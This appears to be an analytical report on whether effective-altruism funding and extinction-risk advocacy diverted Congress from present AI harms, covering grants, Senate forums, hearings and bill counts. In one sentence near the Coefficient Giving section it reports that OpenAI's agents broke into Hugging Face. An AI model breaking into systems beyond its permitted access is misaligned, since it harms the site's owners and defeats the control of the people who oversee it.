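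Evidence about the fellows' work and opinions is mixed and mostly anecdotal. One example Zwetsloot gave of their work, auditing AI tools for equity, addresses a present harm. The Washington Examiner's 2025 investigation, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, quotes Horizon's denial of screening and cites a source close to the institute who described a wide range of views among fellows. Some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI. But an effective altruism website lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", so some applicants presumably arrive with that interest. A better test would compare fellows' briefings with those written by AI staff in similar offices that have no fellow.

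### The grants to CSET, RAND and the Center for AI Safety

Bordelon also traced Open Philanthropy's money to organizations that advise the government or campaign for new policies. The largest recipient was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that studies technology and national security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the launch grant, and the foundation later added a second large one. CSET described this increase as $42 million, about $3 million more than the funder's figure. The two may group the grants differently, since Open Philanthropy also gave CSET money in January 2021.

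Open Philanthropy funded RAND, a much older research organization, on unusually loose terms. It let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the first gift, and he put it into a technology policy training program and a research fund. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife make many of these grants, dates that gift to April 2023 in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a larger gift that October, also at Matheny's discretion. This freedom counts against the idea that the funder dictated RAND's research, though a funder would also offer it to someone whose priorities it already shared.

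The word "network" fairly describes the people involved. Matheny founded CSET and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Zwetsloot worked at CSET after a few months as a contractor at OpenAI. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, handled the CSET launch grant and recommended the first gift to RAND.

The Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement, received much less. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* describes a group doing technical research and field-building. By April 2023, a month before the statement, the description in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* had changed to "research, field-building, and advocacy to reduce existential risks". In October, the month of the Politico investigation, Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* provided about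 one more year of operating support. The funder was therefore supporting the center while it prepared the statement, but was ending that support by the time Bordelon's investigation came out.

| Recipient | Amount | Awarded | Main use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort of fellows | $2.87 million | For 2022 | Staffing, in AI and biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 | Staffing and training | Washington Examiner |
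| CSET | $55 million over five years | January 2019 | Research | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | $38.9 million over three years | 2021 | Research | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Policy training and research | Good Ventures |
| RAND | $10.5 million | October 2023 | At Matheny's discretion | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.16 million | November 2022 | Research and field-building | Open Philanthropy |
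| Center for AI Safety | $4.03 million | April 2023 | Research, field-building and advocacy | Good Ventures |
| Center for AI Safety | $1.87 million | October 2023 | Operating costs | Good Ventures |

The table leaves out Open Philanthropy's $14 million gift to RAND for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy did not describe any of these grants as money for lobbying. The closest is the mention of advocacy in the 2023 descriptions of the Center for AI Safety.

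### The licensing proposal

Bordelon reported that Jeff Alstott of RAND had circulated a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff. Alstott, whose organization had Open Philanthropy funding, was proposing a specific remedy to the people who draft bills, whereas Horizon can say that it only supplies people who understand technology. Of Bordelon's findings, this one best fits the critics' claim that Congress was being steered toward the wrong rules.

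Deborah Raji objected to licensing because of its effect on competition. "There will only be a subset of companies positioned to accommodate a licensing regime", she said, and she argued that Open Philanthropy was promoting it to protect the large firms in its own network. Her prediction about who could afford to comply is reasonable, but her account of the motive is weaker. Although Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit then and the grant came with no shares. A funder that thinks advanced AI might kill everyone also has a more obvious reason to want the most capable models to require government approval.

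Sending a proposal to 40 staff members shows effort but is little evidence of how many of them took it up. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing in September, but Sam Altman had asked the Senate for much the same thing in May, so it would be difficult to separate Alstott's influence from Altman's.

### Money for work on present harms

The present-harms critics had wealthy supporters too. The Ford and MacArthur foundations had given grants to Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, Timnit Gebru's DAIR, and AI for the People, a nonprofit working on AI and racial justice. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, the two foundations and eight others announced an AI initiative built around priorities that Vice President Harris had set out. The announcement drew attention for its figure of $200 million.

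The foundations described that figure differently. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* describes the ten as "collectively contributing more than $200 million", which sounds like a new fund. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest*, they are "already investing" that much. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* also describes "$200 million invested in this field", after years of work. Together, the announcements suggest that much or all of the money was already committed. None of them gives the years the figure covers.

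The initiative's priorities were democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, accountability for AI companies, and international rules. Laleh Ispahani of Open Society gave the example of racially based "risk scoring" tools that needlessly keep people in prison. Like funders on the safety side, the foundations spent some of the money on influencing policy. They paid for efforts to build policymakers' understanding of AI, and for advocacy to get civil society "a seat at the table" when governments write international rules.

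The foundations' $200 million exceeds the roughly $136 million in grants in the table, but the two totals differ too much in what they cover to establish that the present-harms side was better funded. More than two thirds of the $136 million went to CSET, over a period starting in 2019, for national security research that mostly has little to do with extinction. The $200 million has no stated period and includes work with little bearing on the dispute, such as redefining computer science education. Neither total includes company lobbying, on which five large technology firms spent nearly $69 million in 2022 alone, on all subjects.

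A fairer comparison would cover the same years and the same kind of spending, such as what each side paid to place people in congressional offices. The ten foundations didn't publish the breakdown needed for this. Total spending is also a poor measure of access. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, a small sum next to CSET's budget, but its fellows worked directly for senators.

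These figures also give little support to the claim that safety groups took money from groups working on bias and surveillance. Ford, MacArthur and their partners were still funding that work in November 2023. The two sides' donors overlap slightly. The Hewlett Foundation supported CSET, and Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, lists $75,000 to Horizon in 2024 from the Packard Foundation, one of the ten. Amounts like that would not have made much difference. The safety side may still have outspent the critics on staff.

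### Access, intent and what the offices did

Bordelon's findings about access are solid, because Open Philanthropy's own grant records confirm much of them. The evidence of intent is also good. Open Philanthropy filed the fellowship under biosecurity and "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and it had said in 2021 that US policy would shape how these technologies developed.

None of this shows that Heinrich, Rounds, Young or Blumenthal dropped any work on present harms. Even in the passage about diversion, Bordelon was reporting what critics feared would happen.

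Offices and fellows also choose each other. The senators leading on AI had the most reason to want a fellow, and they would probably have heard a lot about catastrophic risk anyway. So even if offices with fellows were more interested in extinction risk than offices without them, the fellows might not be the cause.

Whether a fellow pushes other work aside depends partly on what the office would have done without one. When Open Philanthropy advertised its own program, it cited figures from two similar ones. In 2019, 100 offices were interested in 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and in 2020 TechCongress, which also places technologists in Congress, received seven offers for each of its fellows. Offices wanted far more technical help than they could get, so a Horizon fellow probably didn't take a place from someone who would have worked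 on hiring algorithms. In some offices the alternative may have been no expert. However, an extra fellow cannot give a senator more time.

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "a conflict of interest" for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. This objection doesn't depend on whether the arrangement diverted attention from present harms. It would also apply to a fellow who spent the whole year on facial recognition, if the funder had a stake in that issue.

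### Horizon and its funder since 2023

Horizon has grown considerably. The Washington Examiner reported in 2025 that it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. Horizon said in its review of 2025, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed*, that its programs had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy over three years. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an early evaluation, reports that everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, but its finding also supports the critics' view that a placement's influence can last well beyond a year or two.

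It has also become harder to tell who pays for Horizon. The largest gifts that Grantable lists for 2024 are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program. Both manage donor-advised funds, which can pass money on without naming the donor.

Suspicion now falls on export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Horizon's profiles mention one fellow who worked in support of the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it. As in 2023, there was a fellow in the office and a bill that people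 close to the funder would like, but there is no account of the fellow's role in it. National security hawks also want these controls for their own reasons, and it isn't obvious that work on chip exports takes attention away from bias or privacy.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is looking for more AI safety work to fund. Its 2026 call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, sought people to start ambitious new projects. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a $36 million grant from the foundation supports Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. Stan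 reasonably worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies may come to depend on how much those companies are worth, which would be a more serious conflict of interest than a 2017 grant to a nonprofit.

The loudest attacks on effective altruism now come from the government. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe a campaign by Trump administration officials in September 2026, including a Pentagon post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". The critics of 2023 thought the movement's money was keeping Congress from regulating companies' current products, while these officials object that the movement wants regulation at all. A network could in principle both promote regulation and impede it, by winning rules for frontier models at the expense of other rules. But evidence that it helped bring about regulation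 would not show that it had crowded out other rules. Nolan and Forlini also report that, by the time of the campaign, 63% of Americans in a Politico poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so lawmakers in 2026 had reason to take up the subject regardless of who paid their staff.

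## Hearings and Senate forums

Schumer hosted the AI Insight Forums from September to December 2023 with Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators he relied on for AI legislation. The forums are a good test of whether extinction warnings took attention away from present harms, because they used Senate leaders' scarce time. Committee hearings are a weaker test, but Congress held more of them and most left a public record.

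### Nine forums and 165 seats

Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023) lists the guests, the topics and, where possible, the senators who attended. The table below sorts the guests by employer. "Business" covers companies, investors, consultancies and trade associations. Think tanks count as nonprofits whoever pays for them, and Georgetown's CSET counts as a university.

Miller gives no full guest list for the first forum, so the sector figures in that row are minimums combined from two sources. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 guests, and CDIA, a trade group for consumer-data companies, named most of the others.

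| Forum | Theme | Guests | Business | Unions | Nonprofits and think tanks | Universities | Other | Senators besides the hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (13 September) | Opening session | 22 | 13 or more | 3 or more | 3 or more | 1 or more | unknown | More than 65, hosts included |
| 2 (24 October) | Innovation | 21 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | No list; a reporter saw at least 3 |
| 3 (1 November) | Workforce | 15 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | No list |
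| 4 (1 November) | High-impact uses | 16 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | No list |
| 5 (8 November) | Elections and democracy | 18 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 11 across forums 5 and 6 |
| 6 (8 November) | Privacy and liability | 16 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 across forums 5 and 6 |
| 7 (29 November) | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 (6 December) | Risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
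| 9 (6 December) | National security | 21 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A guest's employer is only a rough guide to what they would say. Margaret Mitchell counts as business because she works at Hugging Face, although she is one of the best-known present-harms critics. Other people would sort some guests differently, and Miller's breakdown of the fourth forum accounts for only 14 of its 16 guests. Slightly fewer than 165 people filled the 165 seats, because at least three guests came twice: Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; Alex Karp of Palantir; and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation. Miller wrote that two guests came twice.

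The figures for senators have bigger problems. Miller has no list of senators for three of the forums and combines the two held on 8 November, so readers can't tell whether more senators attended the one on privacy than the one on elections. A senator who stayed for five minutes counts the same as one who stayed for two hours. Mike Capps, a guest at the seventh forum, told Fortune (2023) that many senators dropped in just to listen, whereas Miller names five. Capps also saw around 80 congressional staff taking notes, who may have included some of the Horizon fellows.

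Allowing for those gaps, one of the nine forums was on doomsday scenarios, and Miller names only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, as attending it besides the hosts. Five forums were mainly about AI's existing effects on work, lending and health care, elections, privacy, and copyright. This program suggests that extinction warnings did not take over Schumer's agenda.

The drop from more than 65 senators to two is much weaker evidence. The first forum brought together Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, and no later forum came close to its attendance. A fairer comparison is the national security forum, held the same day as the forum that drew two senators. It drew five besides the hosts, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

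### The first forum and the complaints about it

Each guest at the first forum had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, according to Fortune (2023). Musk and Schmidt raised existential risk. Zuckerberg brought up open-source models, and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed licensing. Cecilia Kang of The New York Times reported that Musk told the room, "If someone takes us out as a civilization, all bets are off". Musk didn't answer when Deborah Raji responded by questioning the safety of self-driving cars, specifically Tesla's Autopilot, which was under scrutiny after the deaths of some drivers.

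That exchange sums up the dispute, but it's hard to know how much of the three hours resembled it. Miller lists the topics as elections and deepfakes, high-risk uses, jobs, national security, and privacy, including facial recognition. Existential risk isn't on the list, although at least two guests raised it. Miller had only official statements, leaks and guests' remarks to the press, so the list probably omits other topics too.

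Representatives of the present-harms side attended the Senate forum, including Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Janet Murguía of the Latino civil-rights group UnidosUS, and the heads of the AFL-CIO, the Writers Guild and the American Federation of Teachers. Wiley told Bloomberg Government, in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, that the forum was a chance to bring in "people who are going to be on the receiving end" of the technology.

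Others thought the guest list was badly unbalanced. Raji wrote before the forum that civil society, academia and advocacy groups were severely underrepresented, and suspected that people in government wrongly assumed those groups knew less about the technology. Suresh Venkatasubramanian told The Daily Beast that the first forum would set the tone, and that industry's dominance showed whose voices Congress took more seriously. Emily Bender said the people who build AI are among the last she would want Congress to spend time consulting. A *READ OUT* from Sen. Martin Heinrich's office called the same forum "balanced, diverse, and bipartisan". The guest list better supports the critics, since 13 of the 22 guests were technology chief executives.

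Senators in both parties objected to meeting in private. Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the press could not attend and that senators could not ask questions aloud, though they could submit them in writing. Josh Hawley called it "ridiculous" that "monopolists" were telling senators how to shape the rules. Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer said senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field, and that he likened the process to the one behind the 2022 law that subsidized American chipmaking. He told Kang that a private meeting kept guests from playing to the press and that later ones would probably be public, but those were private too.

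These complaints are about companies. Nobody quoted here objected that safety groups had taken civil-rights groups' seats, and little in the later guest lists suggests that they had. From the second forum to the ninth, businesses held 59 of the 143 seats, nonprofits and think tanks 43, universities 21 and unions 13. Organizations devoted mainly to catastrophic risk had very few. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attended the innovation forum, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, attended the eighth. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement, had no seat.

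Gebru, Bender, Buolamwini and Whittaker, some of the most prominent critics, were not among the guests either. The AI Now Institute had not been part of the conversations with Schumer's office when its managing director, Sarah Myers West, complained that fear-mongering about future harms could distract from present ones. But Mitchell, Raji, Venkatasubramanian, Janet Haven and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan attended, as did Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

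### Schumer asks for a probability of doom

Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving each of the 17 guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the odds they put on a disastrous and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence. The first hour covered risks and the second covered how to reduce them.

Miller interviewed several guests afterwards. Bourgon had given a figure in double digits but thought an exact number wasn't very useful, because every plausible one was unacceptably high. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had signed the pause letter, rejected the question. He said the outcome depends on what people decide, so it isn't something to forecast like the weather. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also declined to name a number and compared the risk to other hypothetical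 ones, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

According to Russell, several guests answered zero, and these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. This counts against the idea that companies promote talk of extinction to escape rules on their current products, at least for those investors and executives. But Russell is not a neutral witness, and guests from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives had signed the extinction statement, also attended. Guests told Miller that those present quickly dismissed another suspicion, that companies like OpenAI were raising the alarm to get rules that would keep competitors out.

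The argument for prioritizing near-term harms also came up at this forum. Okezue Bell, president of the youth advocacy group Fidutam, said that one of the most contentious questions was whether general intelligence should be the main doomsday scenario to worry about. He said many guests argued that dealing with near-term harms would help prevent long-term ones. Fidutam warned that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into much larger risks. Haven, who also sat on the federal government's AI advisory committee, made her plea for controls on existing harms in a submission to this forum, and Ballantyne represented the unions. The agenda also included deepfakes and competition with China.

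Bender and Hanna (2023), in *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, a podcast episode with the journalist Justin Hendrix, discussed the limitations of the year's hearings, overdue laws on data privacy, and what the episode's summary calls the "alarmist fixation on so-called 'p(doom)'". They have a point about the symbolism, since a Senate majority leader asking 17 experts for their odds of doom shows how much attention the subject had gained since March. Bourgon was glad that senators were taking it seriously enough to discuss. But as evidence of diverted time, it amounts to one session of about two hours, and some of the guests spent it arguing for attention to present harms.

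### What else competed with present harms

In the other forums, present harms seem to have competed for time with subjects other than extinction risk. The fourth forum, on high-impact uses of AI, gave sixteen guests two hours. Several people told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of that time. He reportedly described how Ukraine had used his software to identify Russian soldiers and how others had used it to find child predators. A labor leader countered that facial recognition can also track workers and identify protesters. Bank representatives talked mostly about AI's benefits, and Dominique Harrison, who works on racial equity, said she ran out of time to raise her hand again about lending algorithms. Mitchell wrote "EVERYTHING" when asked what else she would have liked the forum to discuss.

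The fourth forum was officially devoted entirely to present harms, but they still lost out there, because the meeting was short and a salesman's examples displaced them, not because of extinction-risk advocacy. A count of forums by topic misses this loss.

At the workforce forum, Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United argued that hospitals were replacing nurses' judgment with error-prone algorithms, some of them racially biased. She wanted employers to be required to show that such tools are safe and fair. Claude Cummings Jr. of the Communications Workers of America asked the government to ban abusive surveillance at work and to let people appeal an AI system's decision to a human. Schumer opened the elections forum by saying that the danger "isn't theoretical", since campaigns had already run ads with AI-generated images. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law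 told senators about two men who had made 85,000 robocalls in 2020, mostly to Black Americans, to discourage them from voting by mail. The men had used primitive technology, and Hewitt worried about what they could do with cloned voices and better data.

The privacy forum provided some evidence that alarm about AI helps every cause. Guests largely agreed that AI legislation needed privacy rules. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Miller that an AI bill might be "the impetus for finally getting" a comprehensive federal privacy law, assuming the AI bill advanced. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, however, said that many people had used fear about future risks to attack open-source AI, in ways he thought unwarranted and possibly self-interested.

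China was the clearest rival to present harms for attention. At the national security forum, where concern about surveillance competed with concern about an arms race, Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times in opening remarks of roughly 450 words. He gave the first questions to Schmidt, who wanted more government money for AI. Two civil-liberties groups and one union were there to push back against the many defense and technology companies. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union said afterwards that enforceable safeguards for civil rights had "barely taken shape" in national security, where the government's use of AI is among its most advanced and least open. The ACLU also objected in writing to "sweeping exemptions" from federal AI safeguards for intelligence and defense agencies.

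### Committee hearings from March to July

Congress was holding AI hearings before the extinction warnings began. On 8 March 2023, two weeks before the date on the pause letter, a House subcommittee and a Senate committee each held one. The ethicist Merve Hickok told the House subcommittee that it needed to hear from people whom facial recognition had falsely identified. She also suggested more hearings and a possible "Algorithmic Safety Bureau", according to *Advances in AI* (2023), a page of press coverage collected by her organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

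Venkatasubramanian testified to the Senate committee, along with Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology. In her written testimony, Givens (2023) credited the committee with several laws on how the government uses AI, including one on training the officials who buy it, and urged it to keep measuring and addressing potential harms. The law firm Wilson Sonsini found a common concern in both hearings that the government wasn't ready to harness or regulate what was coming. The critics' ideas were therefore well represented at the start.

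Ten weeks later, on 16 May, Sam Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and asked for licensing. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, began by playing a statement that AI had written in his style and read in a clone of his voice. According to Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI*, he then listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud and voice cloning as harms. Akin Gump (2023), another law firm, reports that he called the displacement of millions of workers his "biggest nightmare". The Brennan Center notes that Hawley compared AI to the atomic bomb, but the harms Blumenthal listed were similar to those in the White House's Blueprint.

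Chamber of Progress' *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots* similarly describes lawmakers as concerned about deepfakes, misinformation, copyright and lost jobs. Senators named present harms and then discussed licensing, so the critics' complaint about this hearing would have to be about remedies.

By its hearing on 25 July, the same subcommittee had changed its emphasis. The witnesses were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. None of them specialized in discrimination, surveillance or labor. Blumenthal told them that experts had warned of dangers including "potentially even human extinction". He wanted a regulatory agency that would also fund research on countermeasures against AI systems that escape control.

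This hearing is the best evidence in the congressional record for the diversion charge. Eight weeks after the extinction statement, a subcommittee with privacy in its name, led by the two senators about to propose licensing, gave a session to people worried about catastrophe. But the hearing doesn't show displacement, which would take some sign that Blumenthal had planned a different hearing for July or that the subcommittee then left present harms alone. The subcommittee continued to address present harms. Its September witnesses were Microsoft's president, Nvidia's chief scientist and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, and in 2024 it held hearings on journalism and election deepfakes.

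Elsewhere extinction was a minor theme. At a House Science Committee hearing in June, the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, began her list of risks with misinformation and discrimination, went on to cybersecurity, and ended with existential risk. She said "some have even posited" that last risk, according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Bloomberg Law, in *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*, counted eight more hearings and three Senate briefings after Altman's appearance, on subjects including human rights, global competition and intellectual property.

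### The autumn hearings

In the week of the first forum, while reporters were watching Musk and Zuckerberg, committees in both chambers examined how the government uses and buys AI. The law firm Mintz (2023) covered three hearings that week. One was Hartzog's, and the Senate Commerce Committee held another, on transparency. Its witnesses included Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-600*). The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held the third, on government purchasing, and Nextgov's *Congress's week of AI* (2023) describes House hearings on the same subject.

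Rules about what software government agencies may buy matter to the present-harms agenda because they can affect who gets benefits and whom the police look for, without requiring a new law for the whole economy.

*Congress' Growing Focus on AI Policy* (Bryan and Hubbard, 2023) reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee held its first AI hearing of the year in October, titled "Safeguarding Data and Innovation". Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, raised bias at another House hearing that autumn, on managing AI's risks, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Bender took part in a hearing on the same subject. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who has worked on the ethics of AI for over a decade, testified before the Senate Homeland Security committee on 8 November, the day of the elections and privacy forums. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on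 AI* (2023) lists Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI at Harvard, among the witnesses at a House hearing on 6 December, the day Schumer held the last two forums.

Present-harms witnesses kept testifying after the extinction warnings, before roughly the same kinds of committee as in March. They were less common at the sessions that drew the most press coverage. A critic could reasonably say that testifying at a procurement hearing few people watch doesn't make up for not appearing beside Altman. But most of the people at the prominent sessions ran large companies, and they would probably have been invited in any year when a chatbot was front-page news.

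### Two attempts to read the hearings systematically

Law firms and journalists pick out quotations, which can support almost any account of 15 hours of talk. Two groups of hearings have been studied more methodically.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings in the Judiciary subcommittee's "Oversight of AI" series, three from 2023 and three from 2024. Leach used thematic analysis, grouping passages of one to six lines under broad themes and looking for beliefs about AI that industry witnesses put forward and senators then repeated.

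Three beliefs stood out. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman had said that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not yet do so. Senators tended to drop the qualifications when they repeated such claims, and Blumenthal spoke of curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses". The second was that AI is inevitable. Nvidia's William Dally and Senator Cory Booker both compared it to a genie that nobody can put back in the bottle. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies are building the country's values into the technology and must stay ahead of China. In Leach's reading, these beliefs together obscured existing harms, from discrimination to energy use.

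This supports the critics' complaint that Congress neglected present harms, but it gives a different cause, since none of the three beliefs is about extinction. The belief in inevitability, which Leach thinks protected companies from the critics, also worked against safety groups, at least in these hearings. Blumenthal used it to dismiss the pause, the extinction campaign's best-known request, saying, "I don't think it's going to happen".

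The study has limits as a test of the charge. Leach set out to trace industry influence, so it isn't surprising that industry's themes emerged. A reader looking for talk of extinction might have found a fourth theme. The paper gives representative quotations but no counts, so it doesn't show how often senators brought up discrimination. It also gives little weight to harms that senators did name, such as those in Blumenthal's opening list.

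The participant numbers don't agree either. Leach writes that 21 people testified, which matches the paper's table, but later that industry supplied "ten of sixteen participants". The table labels eight people only as "tech industry". The industry total reaches 13 only if it includes people whom Leach also assigns to another field, such as Mitchell and Bengio, or who had left the industry, such as the former OpenAI employee and whistleblower William Saunders. Whether industry "overwhelmingly" dominated depends on whether people like Saunders are counted as industry.

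For *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023), Chamber of Progress used an AI model to sort the testimony from 28 hearings by topic. It found that Republicans were far more likely to bring up China and American competitiveness, and Democrats more likely to bring up discrimination, misinformation and labor. Early in the year, the group found, lawmakers were playing deepfake audio and discussing a new federal agency. By December, according to the study's author, Ruth Whittaker, they had moved toward regulating sector by sector, "examining specific harms and their remedies".

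If Chamber of Progress is right, attention moved toward specific harms in the months when the extinction warnings should have been having their effect, which counts against the diversion charge. However, Chamber of Progress is a technology-industry coalition with corporate partners. It says the partners have no vote or veto over its positions, but an industry group has an obvious reason to welcome news that Congress has lost interest in a new AI agency. Its announcement gives no figures for any topic and doesn't mention extinction, so readers can't use it to check how much time extinction risk took up.

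A better study is possible. *When Science Communication Meets Politics* (Liu and Li, 2026) comes close, using topic modeling to analyze a House hearing on 23 March 2023 at which members questioned the head of TikTok. Topic modeling is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of a text each group accounts for. The researcher then reads the groups and names them. About 27% of the members' questions concerned the Chinese Communist Party and 20% TikTok's Chinese parent company, while a separate privacy topic accounted for under 12%. The topics overlap, since many of the questions about the Party were also about Americans' data. But the results again suggest that in 2023 rivalry with China took up much of the attention that might otherwise have gone to privacy alone.

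No comparable breakdown of the AI hearings into discrimination, surveillance, jobs and extinction seems to exist, partly because hearing transcripts are hard to analyze. *C-QUERI* (2025), which introduces a data set of questions and answers from congressional hearings, notes that they are public but rarely come in a form that makes it possible to study who asked what and how witnesses replied. Researchers could use such data to compare each committee's hearings in the months before and after the pause letter.

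### Why a seat isn't influence

Even a perfect count of seats and minutes would only partly answer the main question, because lawmakers choose the witnesses and may choose people who share their views. Scholars of Congress generally expect this, especially from members of the majority. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) found that pattern in hearings on abortion but not in hearings on genetically modified food, a more technical subject on which members seemed to want information. AI in 2023 was probably closer to the food case. Schumer admitted that Congress lacked knowledge of the technology, which would make its choice of whom to learn from more important than usual. Still, Bengio and Russell may not have changed Blumenthal's mind in July, since he may have invited them because the extinction statement had already changed it.

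Members also decide how to use testimony. Liu and Li cite a study of 22 academics who testified about higher education, which found that legislators played testimony up or down depending on whether it suited their policy goals. A civil-rights leader can speak for three minutes without influencing a bill, while an executive who says little in public can see the same senator privately the next day. Hearings are also partly performance, and a senator may bring up the atomic bomb because it will make the evening news.

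Schumer's questions to his guests did not always match his priorities for legislation. A week before he asked them for their odds of doom, he told reporters that AI in elections was one of his highest legislative priorities. After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees "to actually step in", and the hosts then wrote their roadmap.

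## Bills introduced in Congress

By the time Schumer's forums ended in December 2023, congressional committees already had many AI bills before them. A bill has to state who must do what, so it is better evidence than a hearing of the remedies a member of Congress has in mind. It is much weaker evidence of how members divide their time, since a senator who introduces one bill can introduce another the same week.

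### Why the counts differ

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 88 federal AI bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. The institute finds state AI laws by searching for the phrase "artificial intelligence", and it probably counted federal bills similarly. Such a search picks up a lot of legislation that is mostly about something else. The institute cites, for example, a 2019 spending act that mentions AI mainly to encourage agencies to consider training workers. It found 28 AI-related laws that countries had passed in 2023 and rated only two as highly relevant to AI.

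The Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* lists over 150 bills for the whole 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025. It includes only bills that would do something specific, such as restrict high-risk AI, require testing or labels, create a regulator, or order a study that could inform regulation. Because this rule is narrower than Stanford's, the tracker lists fewer bills for two years than Stanford does for one. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *List of AI bills before Congress* (2024) has 41 for the two years because it is limited to "major" bills, although it also includes drafts not yet introduced.

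The lists also differ on whether anything passed. Stanford HAI counts one federal AI law in 2023, while the Brennan Center says none of the bills it tracks became law. Both can be right. The annual defense act for 2024 included a competition to detect and watermark AI-generated content, so a keyword search would catch it, but a list of AI regulation would not.

According to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2023), 2% of federal AI bills became law in 2021 and 10% in 2022. The 2023 rate was one out of 181, or about 0.6%. It is fairer to compare this with 2021, because 2022 was the second year of a Congress, when bills have had longer to pass. The 2023 rate was still lower than the 2021 rate, but a large increase in the number of bills will lower the rate whatever the bills are about.

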